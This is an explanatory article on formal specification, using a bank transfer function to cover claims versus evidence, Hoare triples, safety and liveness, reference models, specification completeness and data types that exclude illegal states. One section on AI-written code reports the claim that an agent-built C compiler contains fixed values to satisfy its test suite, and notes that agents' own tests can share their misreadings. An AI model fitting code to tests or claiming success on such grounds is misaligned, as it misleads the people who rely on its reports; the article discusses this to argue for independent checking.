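# Formal specification: stating what a system must do and tying each claim to its evidence

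## Claims, specifications and evidence

In software engineering, formal specification is the practice of writing down what a computer system must do in a language, usually a mathematical one, exact enough that a person or a program can check the system against the text. It is used with formal verification, which applies mathematical methods to show that a system meets its specification or to find where it fails. A formal specification describes what the system should do and leaves open how. A program is correct or incorrect only with respect to some statement of what it should do, so two people with different statements in mind can disagree about the same program without either being mistaken. Most companies have judged formal specification too costly for ordinary software and have relied on testing and code review.

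### A small example and its vocabulary

The example from here on is a function that moves money between two accounts in a bank's records. Its inputs are the paying account a, the receiving account b, and the amount n.

```
transfer(a, b, n):
    x = balance of a
    y = balance of b
    if n > x: refuse
    balance of a = x - n
    balance of b = y + n
```

With 100 in a, 50 in b and n = 30, the function leaves 70 in a and 80 in b. With n = 120, it rejects the transfer and leaves both balances unchanged.

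The bank wants to tell its customers that no transfer creates or destroys money and no balance goes below zero. This is a *claim*, a statement that someone asserts about a system and that may be true or false. It is rather loose, because "creates money" could refer to the two accounts involved or to every account in the bank, and the moments at which balances count are unspecified. A *property* is a claim about behaviour that is precise enough that any given behaviour either satisfies it or does not. The next section turns the bank's claim into properties using preconditions, postconditions and invariants (what must hold before an operation, after it, and in every state the system can reach).

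The set of properties that the code must satisfy is the *specification*, and the code itself is the *implementation*, whether a person or an AI system wrote it. The bank has to write the specification separately from the code. If the only description of what `transfer` should do is its own code, the function is correct by definition and there is nothing to check. A separate specification also lets the programmer choose how to meet it. For example, a version that stores a ledger of movements and calculates each balance from it could satisfy the same properties as the five lines above.

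*Evidence* is whatever supports a claim, such as a batch of test runs, an exhaustive search, a proof, or two years of operation without a complaint. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), the international standard on assurance vocabulary, also separates claims from the argument and evidence that support them. Engineers call the document that joins the two an assurance case.

### Verification and validation

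*Verification* is checking that the implementation satisfies the specification. *Validation* is checking that the specification states what the system's users need. A system can pass verification but fail validation. *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), a report by an expert committee of the US National Research Council, describes a much-cited example, an accident at Warsaw airport in September 1993. An Airbus A320 was landing in heavy winds. Its software allowed reverse thrust, which slows an aircraft after touchdown, only once compression of both the left and right landing gear indicated contact with the ground. The aircraft aquaplaned for nine seconds before reverse thrust came on, then overran the runway and hit an embankment. One pilot died, and two other crew members and 51 passengers were seriously injured.

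The software did what its specification required. The airline and its passengers needed reverse thrust to be unavailable only in the air. The two conditions coincide as long as an aircraft without weight on both landing gears is always flying, and in Warsaw that assumption failed. The committee adds that the official investigation blamed the crew for not aborting the landing, even though it noted deficiencies in the software, so the case is weak evidence that a bad specification caused the crash. It is strong evidence that software can meet its specification without meeting its users' needs. Verifying the code against the specification would not have revealed the problem, because the code implemented the specification correctly.

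Users mostly care about things in the world, such as a plane that stops or a patient who gets the right dose, but software controls only the signals at its own interface. An argument that the system does its job must cover both the step from the code to the specification and the step from the specification to the world. A machine can in principle check the first step, but the second depends on assumptions about sensors, drivers or disk drives. The National Research Council says domain experts have to confirm these assumptions. For `transfer`, they would include that the database keeps the numbers the function writes and that those numbers are what the bank owes its customers.

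### Keeping the claim apart from its evidence

Suppose a developer runs `transfer` once, on balances of 100 and 50 with n = 30, sees 70 and 80, and reports, "Tests pass, transfers never lose money." The total was 150 before and after, but the run is evidence only that the function produced the right balances on this occasion with these inputs. The run never took the branch that refuses a transfer, so it doesn't support the claim that a customer who asks for too much will be turned away. If a manager cited the same run to show that "the payments service is reliable", the support would be even weaker than it is for the developer's claim.

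Limited testing of a physical product can be compelling because physical phenomena are continuous, according to the National Research Council. A beam that carries ten tonnes, for example, will also carry nine. Software has no such continuity, so a program that is right at n = 30 may contain a branch that goes wrong at n = 31. Testing every input is also impractical. If each balance and the amount can be any whole number of cents up to 10,000 dollars, there are about 10<sup>18</sup> combinations, and a machine that tried a million per second would need more than 30,000 years. The committee therefore asks developers to show an explicit connection between the tests they ran and the property they claim. The National Research Council concludes that tests alone will rarely suffice for high levels of dependability, and that analysis must provide the remaining evidence.

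The same claim can also rest on evidence of very different strength. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026), a Microsoft Research article on turning what users want into checkable specifications, compares three ways of checking code by how much they cover. Tests cover finitely many inputs. Run-time checks cover every execution in production but detect a violation only when it happens. Proofs cover all possible inputs. A customer who sees only the claim "No transfer creates or destroys money" can't tell whether it rests on an afternoon of testing or a proof. Some evidence is also less direct than it looks. Certification rules for avionics software prescribe a particular kind of testing, and the committee warns that producers may follow the rules and then claim dependability without direct evidence about the product.

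Not every claim needs the strongest evidence available. A railway might tolerate a signal that wrongly shows "stop" once in 10,000 hours, because the result is a delay, but accept a wrong "go" only once in 100 million hours. The committee wants each claim to have its own level, and it allows that field trials may be good enough where little depends on the software. It objects to the absence of any claim at all. When it wrote, Apple and Adobe sold programs "as is" and Google offered "no warranties whatsoever", so users had no definite claim to request evidence for.

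Evidence is also specific to one version of a system in one setting. The committee regards a modified system as a new one, because a local change can alter the behaviour of parts that nobody touched, so developers should re-examine the evidence after every modification. Evidence can stop applying when the setting changes, too. The guidance software of the Ariane 4 rocket was dependable, but engineers reused it in the Ariane 5, where the assumptions about its operating environment no longer held, and the system failed catastrophically. In the summary of its National Academies report, the committee treats software as "guilty until proven innocent" and puts the burden of proof on the developer.

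### When an AI system writes the code

That burden gets heavier when the developer has not read the code. Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, stated in its stock-market listing filing that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026. The filing also says that the daily volume of code per engineer from July to September was more than 45 times the 2024 average, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn, with engineers approving the result; EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) notes that the share across the industry remains unmeasured.

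These figures are themselves fairly loose claims. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) reports that Anthropic's filing does not define a contribution, which might be a line, an edit or a whole set of changes, and that the company acknowledges no third party has verified several of its operating metrics. The trend is still hard to doubt. Anthropic describes its engineers as increasingly directing and reviewing work instead of writing it line by line.

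For most software a colleague's reading has been a large part of the evidence, and reading does not speed up the way writing has. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 300 million work events at 718 firms and compared firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Coding productivity rose, but the gains did not fully carry through to software output. With AI agents, which plan, write and run code with little supervision, reviews took longer, a larger share of code updates needed revision, and reviewers left more comments. So people were still catching problems, at a growing cost in time. How many defects got past them is a separate matter, on which counts of review time and comments are silent. Anthropic's study of its own workforce points the same way: its agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input, according to Business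 Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*

An increase in the amount of code need not lower its quality. Pichai says that in the four weeks after Google introduced its coding agent Argon, code submissions rose by 30% while rollbacks, where engineers reverse an earlier change, fell by a third. Mint's *Why Google CEO Sundar Pichai thinks asking 'how much code AI writes'* cautions that the figures do not establish how much of this is due to AI. Rollbacks also reflect only the errors that somebody noticed, and four weeks is a short time to notice them.

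The other change concerns the author. An agent that has just built `transfer` typically finishes by claiming that the function works and all tests pass. The bank can rerun the tests to check that they pass, but the agent often wrote the tests too, so a misreading of the task can appear in both the code and the tests. In an example from Lahiri, a user asks for a function that removes duplicates from a list of integers. A typical language model writes code that keeps one copy of each number, so 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 becomes 1, 2, 3, 4. But the user wanted to remove every number that repeats, and expected 1, 3, 4. The code runs and looks right, and tests based on the same misreading would all pass.

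Tests from an independent source are better protection, though an agent can fit its code to those as well. A group of AI agents at Anthropic wrote a C compiler, a program that translates source code in the language C into machine instructions. The agents produced 100,000 lines in two weeks for under 20,000 dollars, and the compiler can handle the Linux operating system and several large databases. Leonardo de Moura, who created the proof assistant Lean (a program for writing and mechanically checking proofs), writes in his 2026 essay *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* that the compiler contains fixed values whose purpose is to satisfy the test suite, and that it will not generalise. If he is right, the passing tests support the claim that the compiler gives the expected output on those tests, but they are very little evidence that it will compile other programs correctly.

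De Moura grants that tests on many automatically generated inputs would probably have caught this. He argues more broadly that a sufficiently adversarial system can overfit any fixed testing strategy, and that the remedy is a proof against a specification that defines "correct" independently of the AI that produced the code. He has an obvious interest in proofs, and a proof covers only the property someone thought to state. But the point about independence does not depend on Lean. With a specification from another source, a bank can check the agent's report against something far shorter than 100,000 lines. Someone still has to decide whether the specification is right, and Lahiri argues that the user is the only authority on that.

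The next sections apply four kinds of evidence to `transfer`, each with a different reach.

| Kind of evidence | What it consists of | How far it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | Data types that leave no way to express a forbidden combination of values | Every run, for the rules that the types can express |
| Execution | Runs of the program on chosen or generated inputs, or in live use | The runs that took place |
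| Exhaustive exploration | An automatic search through every reachable state of a finite model of the design | Every state of the model, which is not the code |
| Proof | A mathematical argument, checked by a machine, that the code satisfies a property | Every input, as long as the proof's assumptions hold |

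## How a claim becomes a property that can be checked

### Before, after and always

To make a claim about a piece of code precise, engineers usually write down what must hold before the code runs and what must hold once it has finished. Hoare's *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969) gave this the notation P {Q} R, where Q is a program and P and R are statements about the values of its variables. It means that if P is true before Q starts, R will be true when Q completes. P is the *precondition*, R is the *postcondition*, and programmers call the combination a Hoare triple. The idea is older than the notation. Leroy's *How can we reason about software?* (2021) starts its history with a 1949 paper by Alan Turing, and Hoare credits Robert Floyd, who had attached such statements to flowcharts rather than to program text.

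The bank's claim was that no transfer creates or destroys money and no balance goes below zero. For the two accounts involved, it becomes:

```
Precondition:
    a and b are different accounts
    balance of a ≥ 0, balance of b ≥ 0, n ≥ 0
Postcondition:
    new balance of a + new balance of b
        = old balance of a + old balance of b
    new balance of a ≥ 0, new balance of b ≥ 0
```

Without the precondition, `transfer` can produce wrong balances. Suppose a customer with 100 in an account transfers 30 from that account to itself. The function reads 100 into both x and y, writes 70, then writes 130, and the customer has gained 30. A negative amount can overdraw b. If a holds 100, b holds 50 and n = −60, the function makes the transfer because −60 is not more than 100, and it leaves 160 in a and −10 in b.

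A triple covers only the calls that meet its precondition, so the programmer must ensure that every call does. They can add a check inside the function or in the code that calls it, or choose a data type that excludes negative amounts. A precondition that no call could meet would make the triple true of any program, so preconditions need as much scrutiny as postconditions.

An *invariant* is a property that holds in every state the system can reach. "No balance is below zero" is a candidate. To prove it, we must show that it holds when the bank opens, and that every step from a state where it holds leads to another state where it holds. "The total is unchanged" is a true postcondition of `transfer` but not an invariant, because between the last two lines of `transfer`, 30 has left a and not yet reached b, so the balances are 70 and 50 and the total is 120. This matters if another program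 can read the accounts, or the machine can crash, between those two lines.

Loops need invariants too, because nobody knows in advance how often a loop will run. Hoare's example is division by repeated subtraction. To divide x by y, the program starts with a remainder r = x and a quotient q = 0. As long as y ≤ r, it subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q. The invariant is x = r + y × q. For 17 divided by 5, the pair (r, q) goes from (17, 0) through (12, 1) and (7, 2) to (2, 3), and r + 5q equals 17 every time. The loop stops only when r is less than y, so 3 remainder 2 is the right answer. Hoare's general rule is that if one pass through a loop preserves P whenever the loop's condition is true, then P still holds when the loop ends, and the condition is then false.

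However, the transfer property does not require any money to move. A function with an empty body satisfies it, because it leaves the total unchanged and makes no balance negative. Adding "the balance of a falls by n" to the postcondition rules out the empty function and, because the total is fixed, also forces the balance of b to rise by n.

### Safety and liveness

The stronger postcondition still allows a function that runs forever, because Hoare's triple covers only what holds if the program finishes. He gave no rule for proving that it does. His division program, for example, has no precondition, so y may be 0. The loop then subtracts 0 forever, yet the triple is still true. Hoare therefore describes the property he proved as necessary but not sufficient for correctness.

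Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, sort out what is missing, using a distinction they trace to a 1977 paper by Leslie Lamport. Informally, a *safety* property means that something bad never happens, and a *liveness* property means that something good eventually does. To make this exact, they treat an execution as an infinite sequence of states (a program that stops repeats its last state forever) and a property as a set of executions. A program has the property if every execution it can produce belongs to the set. The definitions are then:

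- P is a safety property if every execution outside P has a finite beginning that no continuation can bring back into P.
- P is a liveness property if every finite beginning has some continuation that puts the whole execution in P.

"No balance is ever below zero" is a safety property. If a balance reaches −10 on Tuesday, the log up to Tuesday is enough to show the violation, and nothing later can undo it. "Every transfer request eventually gets an answer" is a liveness property. A customer who has waited a year may still get an answer tomorrow, so no finite log, and therefore no test run, can refute it. Engineers often add a deadline to make such a claim testable. "Every request gets an answer within two seconds" is a safety property, because a finite log can show that two seconds passed without an answer.

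Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Given a property P, let P* contain every execution whose finite beginnings can each be extended to an execution in P. P* is the smallest safety property that contains P. Now let L contain every execution except those that are in P* but not in P. L is a liveness property, and the executions in both P* and L are exactly those in P. Total correctness of a program splits the same way, into "if it finishes, the result is right" (safety) and "it finishes" (liveness).

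A proof of safety uses an invariant, while a proof of liveness uses a quantity that keeps decreasing but can't decrease forever. One example is the remainder r in Hoare's division program, which falls by at least 1 on each pass as long as y is not 0.

### A slow program as the specification

Anyone who lists properties one at a time may forget one, as the bank did. An alternative is to write a second program, called a *reference model*, that is so simple its correctness is obvious, and to require that the real program always give the same answers. Repeated subtraction is a good reference model for division. It is too slow for a processor to use, since dividing a billion by 3 takes more than 300 million subtractions, but it leaves little doubt about what a fast division routine should return. The property to check is that for every x, and every y above 0, the fast routine returns the same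 quotient and remainder as the reference model. Hoare noted that a programmer may always replace one subroutine with another that meets the same criterion of correctness, and here the reference model supplies that criterion.

The bank could use a complete list of movements as its reference model. To find a balance, the slow program adds up every payment into and out of the account since it opened. `transfer` stores a running balance instead, and the property is that the stored balance equals this sum between transfers. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, uses the same construction for a warehouse. He defines the expected stock as the sum of all receipts and issues so far. The actual stock is what someone would count on the shelves. He treats the claim that the two are equal as a separate assertion about the warehouse, which would be false if stock had been stolen.

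A reference model also specifies details that don't matter. Suppose the slow program lists the numbers that two lists share and returns [4, 5]. A strict comparison would reject a fast program that returns [5, 4], so if the order is irrelevant, the engineer has to compare the results as sets. If one author misreads the task and writes both programs, a reference model gives as little protection as an agent's own tests do.

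### Sound and complete specifications

A specification is *sound* if it rejects no correct behaviour and *complete* if it rejects every incorrect behaviour. The comparison of [4, 5] with [5, 4] was unsound, and the bank's first property was incomplete. Soundness and completeness depend on what the users want, so no program can calculate them outright. In *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, Lahiri (2024) proposes approximating them with tests, each of which pairs an input with its correct output. The specification counts as sound on those tests if it accepts all of them. To measure completeness, Lahiri keeps the inputs, alters the outputs, and calculates the share of altered outputs that the specification rejects. An engineer can use this method before anyone has written the code.

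For `transfer`, take the test with 100 in a, 50 in b and n = 30. The correct output is (70, 80), which both versions of the bank's property accept. Here is how they treat four altered outputs:

| Altered output | What went wrong | Total unchanged, no balance below zero | The same, and a falls by n |
|---|---|---|---|
| (100, 50) | Nothing moved | Accepts | Rejects |
| (70, 50) | 30 disappeared | Rejects | Rejects |
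| (100, 80) | 30 appeared from nowhere | Rejects | Rejects |
| (60, 90) | 40 moved instead of 30 | Accepts | Rejects |

The first version rejects 2 of the 4 alterations, a completeness of 0.5, and the strengthened version rejects all 4. The score depends heavily on the choice of alterations. If the list had contained only (70, 50) and (100, 80), the first version would also have scored 1.0, and nobody would have noticed that it allows a function that does nothing.

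A perfect score on one test is not the end of the matter either. Add a second test, in which the customer asks to move 120 out of 100. The correct output is a refusal that leaves (100, 50), but the strengthened property requires the balance of a to fall by 120, so it rejects the correct behaviour and is unsound. In fact no function could satisfy it on this input, because a would end at −20 and the property also forbids negative balances. There is a further gap that neither test can reveal, because their outputs list only two balances. A function that moves 30 from a to b and also takes 10 from somebody else's account satisfies everything so far. With the same precondition, extended to require that every account start at zero or above, a better postcondition is:

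```
If n ≤ old balance of a:
    new balance of a = old balance of a - n
    new balance of b = old balance of b + n
Otherwise:
    the balances of a and b are unchanged
In either case:
    the balance of every other account is unchanged
```

The bank's two original demands follow from this for all its accounts, not just two of them. For a function this small, the specification is about as long as the code, but in larger programs a few lines of specification can constrain thousands of lines of code.

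Lahiri's own examples show how easily people miss such gaps. He used specifications in Dafny, a programming language in which programmers write pre- and postconditions alongside the code and an automatic prover checks them. One task was to find the elements that two arrays share. GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, wrote a specification with two postconditions: any element of the result must be in both arrays, and the result must have no repeats. Expert reviewers rated this specification strong, the highest of their three grades. For the arrays [3, 4, 5, 6] and [5, 7, 4, 10], the correct result is [4, 5]. But the specification also accepts [4] or [5] alone, and it scores only 0.6 on Lahiri's measure. Lahiri adds in his 2026 article that even an empty list satisfies it, so a program that always returns an empty list would pass, just as the empty transfer function did. Changing the one-way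 implication in the first postcondition (`==>` in Dafny, "only if") to a two-way one (`<==>`, "if and only if") fixes this by requiring every shared element to appear in the result.

Lahiri was able to apply the measure to 64 of the 153 specifications in the collection. With a few exceptions, those that the reviewers had labelled strong scored above 0.66 and those they had labelled weak scored below it. He found at least two more that the reviewers had overrated. One was for the largest difference between any two numbers in a list, but it required only that the answer be at least as large as every difference, so it would accept a million for the list 1, 5. Three other specifications labelled strong failed the soundness check because of errors in the tests. In one test, for example, someone had copied the cube of 5 as 25 instead of 125. When a specification and a test conflict, the error may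 therefore be in either one.

I would not rely on the exact scores. Lahiri's alterations are crude (add or subtract a random number up to 10, drop an element from an array), while his later article says they should resemble the mistakes that people and AI systems make. His tool also counts a specification as rejecting an output when the prover fails to verify that output, and provers sometimes fail on true statements. He expects this to be rare, because the prover has already succeeded on the correct output and only one value has changed. *Can LLMs Reason About Program Semantics?* (2025) measures completeness with mutation testing, a technique that plants small faults and counts how many a check detects. It compares the measure with human judgement on 20 specifications, 8 of which annotators had called complete, and concludes that the measure is reliable, though 20 is a small sample for that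 conclusion.

### From the specification to the world

So far the property concerns numbers in the bank's records. The step from those numbers to the world outside has its own theory. Jackson and Zave (1995), in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, explain it with a turnstile at the entrance to a zoo. The turnstile has a coin slot, a rotating barrier and a lock, and the job is to write the software that controls it. The zoo requires that nobody enter without paying, or more exactly that the number of entries never exceed the number of coins. (Strict alternation of coins and entries would inconvenience a teacher who pays for a whole class.)

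The software can't detect an entry. It receives a signal when a coin goes in and when a visitor pushes the barrier, and it can send signals that lock and unlock the barrier. Jackson and Zave therefore look for facts about the turnstile that hold whatever the software does:

- A visitor has to push the barrier before entering, and nobody can push it again until that visitor is inside.
- Nobody can push the barrier while it is locked.
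- At least 760 milliseconds pass between one push and the next, because hydraulic damping slows the mechanism.

Entries therefore never exceed pushes, so the software only has to keep pushes from exceeding coins, and the specification does not need to mention entries. When visitors have used up all the coins, the software must keep a locked barrier locked and must lock an unlocked one within 760 milliseconds. Jackson and Zave prefer software that waits for part of this time, since another visitor may put in a coin and make the locking unnecessary.

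Jackson writes the general scheme as E, S ⊢ R, where E is the assumptions about the environment, S is the specification and R is the requirement. The symbol ⊢ means that R can be deduced from E and S without further knowledge of the environment. He insists on keeping E and R in separate descriptions because R expresses a wish, which the zoo can negotiate, while E states facts it has to accept, such as how the hydraulics behave.

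If E is false, the software can fully satisfy S while R fails. At Warsaw, the false assumption was that an aircraft without weight on both landing gears is still in the air. van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines* gives another example, a car that should release its handbrake when the driver wants to set off. Software cannot detect what a driver wants, so the specification is to release the brake when the engine speeds up. But an engine also speeds up when the air conditioner starts, so a controller that meets this specification could release the brake when the driver wants to stay parked.

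Many of the assumptions are about people. The bank also requires that only an account's owner can move money out of it. Software cannot detect ownership, but it can check a password as a substitute, which assumes that owners keep their passwords to themselves. Easterbrook (2004), in *What are requirements?*, points out that a password system might work well in an office and fail completely in a care home, where residents share passwords because they can't remember them. The code and the specification are the same in both places. Van Lamsweerde separates assumptions about people's behavior from natural laws because someone may have to make the assumptions true, for instance by writing procedures for people to follow.

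*Engineering and Software Engineering* recounts the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's 1989 argument that a formal specification can and should separate the software from the world around it. Zave holds almost the reverse, that for requirements the environment is "the only thing". The two views conflict less than it seems. Jackson accepts that a good specification lets programmers work without knowing anything about zoos. But someone who does know about zoos has to check E, and a proof that the code satisfies S does not help with that check.

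### "Easy to use" and "fair"

The zoo also required that visitors who have paid should not be prevented from entering. No software can strictly guarantee this, because a queue or a police cordon might be in the way. Jackson and Zave settled for the narrower requirement that if the turnstile is locked and there is a coin in credit, the software must unlock it within 250 milliseconds. An engineer can check this by timing the turnstile. They discuss the requirement under liveness, although the deadline makes it a safety property by Alpern and Schneider's definition.

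Some claims are vague mainly because they contain a vague word. Jackson's remedy is a *designation*, an informal rule for recognising the thing that a term stands for. "x is the mother of y" leaves it unclear whether stepmothers and adoptive mothers count, whereas "x is the genetic mother of y" settles most cases. He gives the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant as an example of what can happen when this step is skipped. An indicator on the control panel showed that a valve was shut when it was open, which contributed to the accident. The indicator was connected to the current in the electromagnet that moved the valve, and nobody had written down what "shut" meant.

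Better definitions help less with a claim like "easy to use". Jackson (2015), in slides that return to the turnstile, lists "quick and easy to use" as a requirement alongside the one about paying. The zoo could substitute a measurable target, such as nine out of ten first-time visitors getting through within 20 seconds without help. That target is precise, but it is about visitors and does not follow from the signals the software sends, so the evidence has to come from watching people use the turnstile. Visitors might get through in 15 seconds and still hate it, so the zoo should report the target it met and not claim that the turnstile is easy to use.

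"Fair" is harder, because it has several precise meanings that conflict. If the bank promises to process transfers fairly, it might mean that it handles requests in order of arrival, which is one of Alpern and Schneider's examples of a safety property, or that no customer waits forever, which is a liveness property. Suppose a company submits 10,000 payments at nine o'clock, just before a pensioner submits a rent payment. If the bank follows the order of arrival, the rent has to wait behind all 10,000. If it takes turns between customers, the rent is paid sooner, but the order of arrival is broken. Logic can't settle which is fairer, so the bank has to choose. If it chooses order of arrival, it can say "we process transfers in the order they arrive" and support that claim with evidence.

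## Data types that cannot express invalid states

The precondition of `transfer` included n ≥ 0, and the programmer had to make sure that every call met it. Another option is to design the data so that nobody can write a call with a negative amount. A *data type* is a set of values and the operations a program may perform on them, such as whole numbers with addition. In a *statically typed* language, such as Java, Rust or TypeScript, a compiler checks before the program runs that each operation receives values of a type it accepts. If no value of the type represents a forbidden state, a program that compiles can't enter that state on any run, tested or not, so successful compilation is the evidence. In a *dynamically typed* language, such as Python or JavaScript, a type mismatch shows up only when the faulty line runs, if at all.

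### Eight combinations, three of them legal

Suppose the bank records the status of an account in three fields:

```
open:       yes or no
closed_on:  a date, or nothing
frozen_by:  an officer, or nothing
```

The bank's rules allow an account to be open, open but frozen by a named officer, or closed on a known date. If we count only whether the date and the officer are present, each of the record's three fields has two possibilities, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations.

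| open | closed_on | frozen_by | Legal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | nothing | nothing | Yes, an open account |
| yes | nothing | officer | Yes, a frozen account |
| no | date | nothing | Yes, a closed account |
| yes | date | nothing | No, open with a closing date |
| yes | date | officer | No, frozen with a closing date |
| no | nothing | nothing | No, closed on no date |
| no | nothing | officer | No, closed on no date and also frozen |
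| no | date | officer | No, closed and also frozen |

Every function that reads an account must either handle the five illegal rows or assume that they never occur. The bank can remove them by replacing the three fields with one type that has three cases:

```
Status = Open
       | Frozen(officer)
       | Closed(date)
```

A status is exactly one of these. The date exists only inside `Closed`, so an open account with a closing date cannot be written. Replacing separate fields with alternatives means the possibilities are added instead of multiplied, so 2 × 2 × 2 becomes 1 + 1 + 1. Many compilers also require code that examines a status to have a branch for each case. A programmer who adds `Status` to `transfer` then has to decide what happens when the paying account is frozen, which the original five lines did not cover.

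A program can check a type for illegal values. The website *Make Illegal States Unrepresentable* refines a simple record step by step until this check finds none. At each step, it generates every value the type can hold, up to a small size, and tests each one against a single rule of legality.

The site takes its name from a maxim of Yaron Minsky, of the trading firm Jane Street. *Make illegal states unrepresentable*, a guide for Python programmers, credits his lecture "Effective ML" with popularising it (ML is a family of programming languages with types like `Status`). Jane Street posted videos of the lecture in March 2011, after he gave a version of it at Harvard. Minsky did not advocate formal methods in general, and wrote in a June 2026 post that he had been telling people for 25 years that the firm was not interested in them. Types that rule out illegal states need no separate proof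 and no tool beyond the compiler, which probably explains much of their appeal to such a firm.

### Parse, don't validate

The amount n usually starts as text that a customer typed into a form. The program could check it in either of two ways:

```
is_positive(n)      → yes or no
parse_amount(text)  → a PositiveAmount, or an error
```

After `is_positive` returns "yes", n is still an ordinary number, and nothing about it records that the check took place. A programmer working on a later part of the code has to check again or hope. `parse_amount` returns a value of a different type. If `transfer` accepts only a `PositiveAmount`, the compiler rejects any call that skips the check, and the customer who moved −60 in the previous section can no longer do so. (Transfers of nothing disappear too.)

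In the 2019 essay *Parse, don't validate*, Alexis King argued for data types that cannot express invalid states. Programmers normally use "parser" for code that turns text into a structure, but King uses it for any function that turns less structured input into more structured output. Some inputs have no valid output, so a parser must be able to fail. King writes that parsing differs from validation almost entirely in "how information is preserved".

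King advises parsing input as early as possible, so that the rest of the program never receives bad data. The podcast *Parse, Don't Validate* describes the alternative, *shotgun parsing*, as scattering input checks through the processing code and hoping that one of them catches the problem. Such a program may detect a malformed date on line 900 of a payment file after it has made 899 payments.

### Structure and guards

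`PositiveAmount` is weaker than `Status` in one respect, because it contains an ordinary number, which could be −60. A restricted constructor, often called a *smart constructor*, prevents this. The programmer puts the type in a module and lets the rest of the program call `parse_amount` but not the raw operation that wraps a number. Thomas (2023) builds a password type this way. His first version wraps text in a type called `Password`, but any code can turn any text into a `Password`, so the name guarantees nothing. He then hides the constructor and includes a comment warning readers to be careful what the module exports.

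King (2020), in *Names are not type safety*, argues that a wrapper on its own is just a name, and that hiding its constructor adds some real safety, though of a far weaker kind than structure gives. No code can create an open account with a closing date, not even code in the module that defines `Status`. But a programmer could add a `subtract` function to the module that defines `PositiveAmount`, and the compiler would accept it even though 30 − 90 would produce a "positive" amount of −60. Automatically generated code that loads saved values can also bypass the check. The evidence for `PositiveAmount` is therefore the compiler's acceptance plus somebody's reading of one module. That is still a good trade-off when the module has 30 lines and the program has 100,000.

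De Goes calls guarded constructors a band-aid on a data model that permits too much, and would rather fix the model. A program could store an amount as a non-negative whole number k that stands for k + 1 cents, so that every stored value is a positive amount. But every addition would then have to correct for the extra cent, and programmers would sometimes forget, so most banks would be better off with the guarded constructor.

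Hillel Wayne makes the same distinction for data in general in *Constructive vs Predicative Data*. A *predicative* design allows many values and selects the valid ones with a yes-or-no test, while a *constructive* design has rules that build only valid values. Wayne prefers constructive designs where they are feasible and gives several reasons why they may not be. If one class of user must name two different emergency contacts, a type with the fields `first_contact` and `second_contact` still allows both fields to hold the same person. Rules such as "not both" and "the password may not contain your username" are also difficult to express constructively.

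A construction can also exclude valid values. To generate a two-digit number that contains a nine, we could pick a number from 90 to 99. Every result is valid, but we miss 8 of the 18 valid numbers, such as 19. Wayne calls this construction sound but not complete. For specifications the two terms swap meanings, so a type that also forbids valid data is an unsound specification.

Wayne's list of hard cases includes arrays with a constrained sum. The bank's balances are an example, since a transfer must leave their total unchanged. No ordinary type for a list of balances expresses this constraint, but a list of movements does if each movement has the form (from, to, amount). With only one amount, whatever leaves one account arrives in the other, and a transfer from an account to itself changes nothing. However, the list doesn't keep balances above zero. Whether a movement of 30 is allowed depends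 on the account's whole history, so the bank still has to check each transfer when it happens.

### Stages and owners

Types can also keep track of how far a process has got. Suppose a large transfer needs a manager's approval before the bank sends it. With a separate type for each stage, the functions are:

```
approve(Draft)    → Approved
send(Approved)    → Sent
```

A call to `send` with a draft does not compile, so the program can't skip approval as long as only `approve` can make an `Approved` value. Programmers call this technique *typestate*. In most languages, it doesn't stop a program from keeping the approved request in a variable and calling `send` on it twice, so the customer could pay the rent twice.

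Rust prevents this with its rules of *ownership*. Each value has one owner at a time. When code passes an ordinary value to a function, the function becomes the owner, and the compiler rejects any later use of the value by the caller. The second `send` therefore fails to compile. Code can also lend a value. The compiler allows any number of readers at once, or a single writer and no readers, and no loan may outlast the value. These rules prevent a program from using memory it has already released, and prevent two parts of a program from changing the same data at the same moment.

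They also catch a bug from the previous section, the transfer from an account to itself. If `transfer` borrows both accounts to change them, such a call would borrow one value twice for writing, which the compiler rejects. The compiler cannot detect the bug if the program loads two copies of the account from a database, because the copies are separate values. Similarly, owning an approved request prevents a second `send` only within one run of one program. If the machine crashes just after sending the payment and restarts from a saved copy, it may send the payment again. Ownership guarantees at most one `send`, but the program can still discard the request without sending it.

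### How many bugs types catch

In *To Type or Not to Type* (2017), the best-known measurement of how many bugs ordinary types catch, Gao, Bird and Barr sampled 400 fixed bugs from 398 public JavaScript projects. For each bug, they went back to the code just before the fix, added type annotations by hand around the faulty lines, and ran two type checkers, Facebook's Flow and Microsoft's TypeScript. Each checker reported an error on 60 of the 400 bugs, or 15% (95% confidence interval 11.5% to 18.5%).

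This probably understates the benefit, because the bugs had already got past the programmers who wrote them, and often past tests and reviewers, while type checking catches many errors within minutes of someone writing them. On the other hand, the researchers knew where each bug was and had read the fix, which a developer at the time could not have done. They also assumed that developers annotate everything and attend to every error.

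The checkers missed 85% of the bugs, and Gao and colleagues classify 78% of those as errors in implementing the specification. An example would be a transfer that takes the fee from the wrong account, which a type checker can't detect because both accounts have the same type. Detection also depends on the power of the type system. TypeScript 2.0, which came out during the study, could require code to handle missing values explicitly, and this raised the number of bugs it detected from 38 to 60. Missing values were also the problem in the account record, where some fields might be empty.

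An earlier experiment was less favourable to static types. In 2010, Stefan Hanenberg had students program in a statically or a dynamically typed version of the same language. *The efficacy of TypeScript* reports that the students using static types were slower and that their code was hardly less error-prone. Hanenberg timed people writing new code, while Gao and colleagues examined bugs that had survived in old code.

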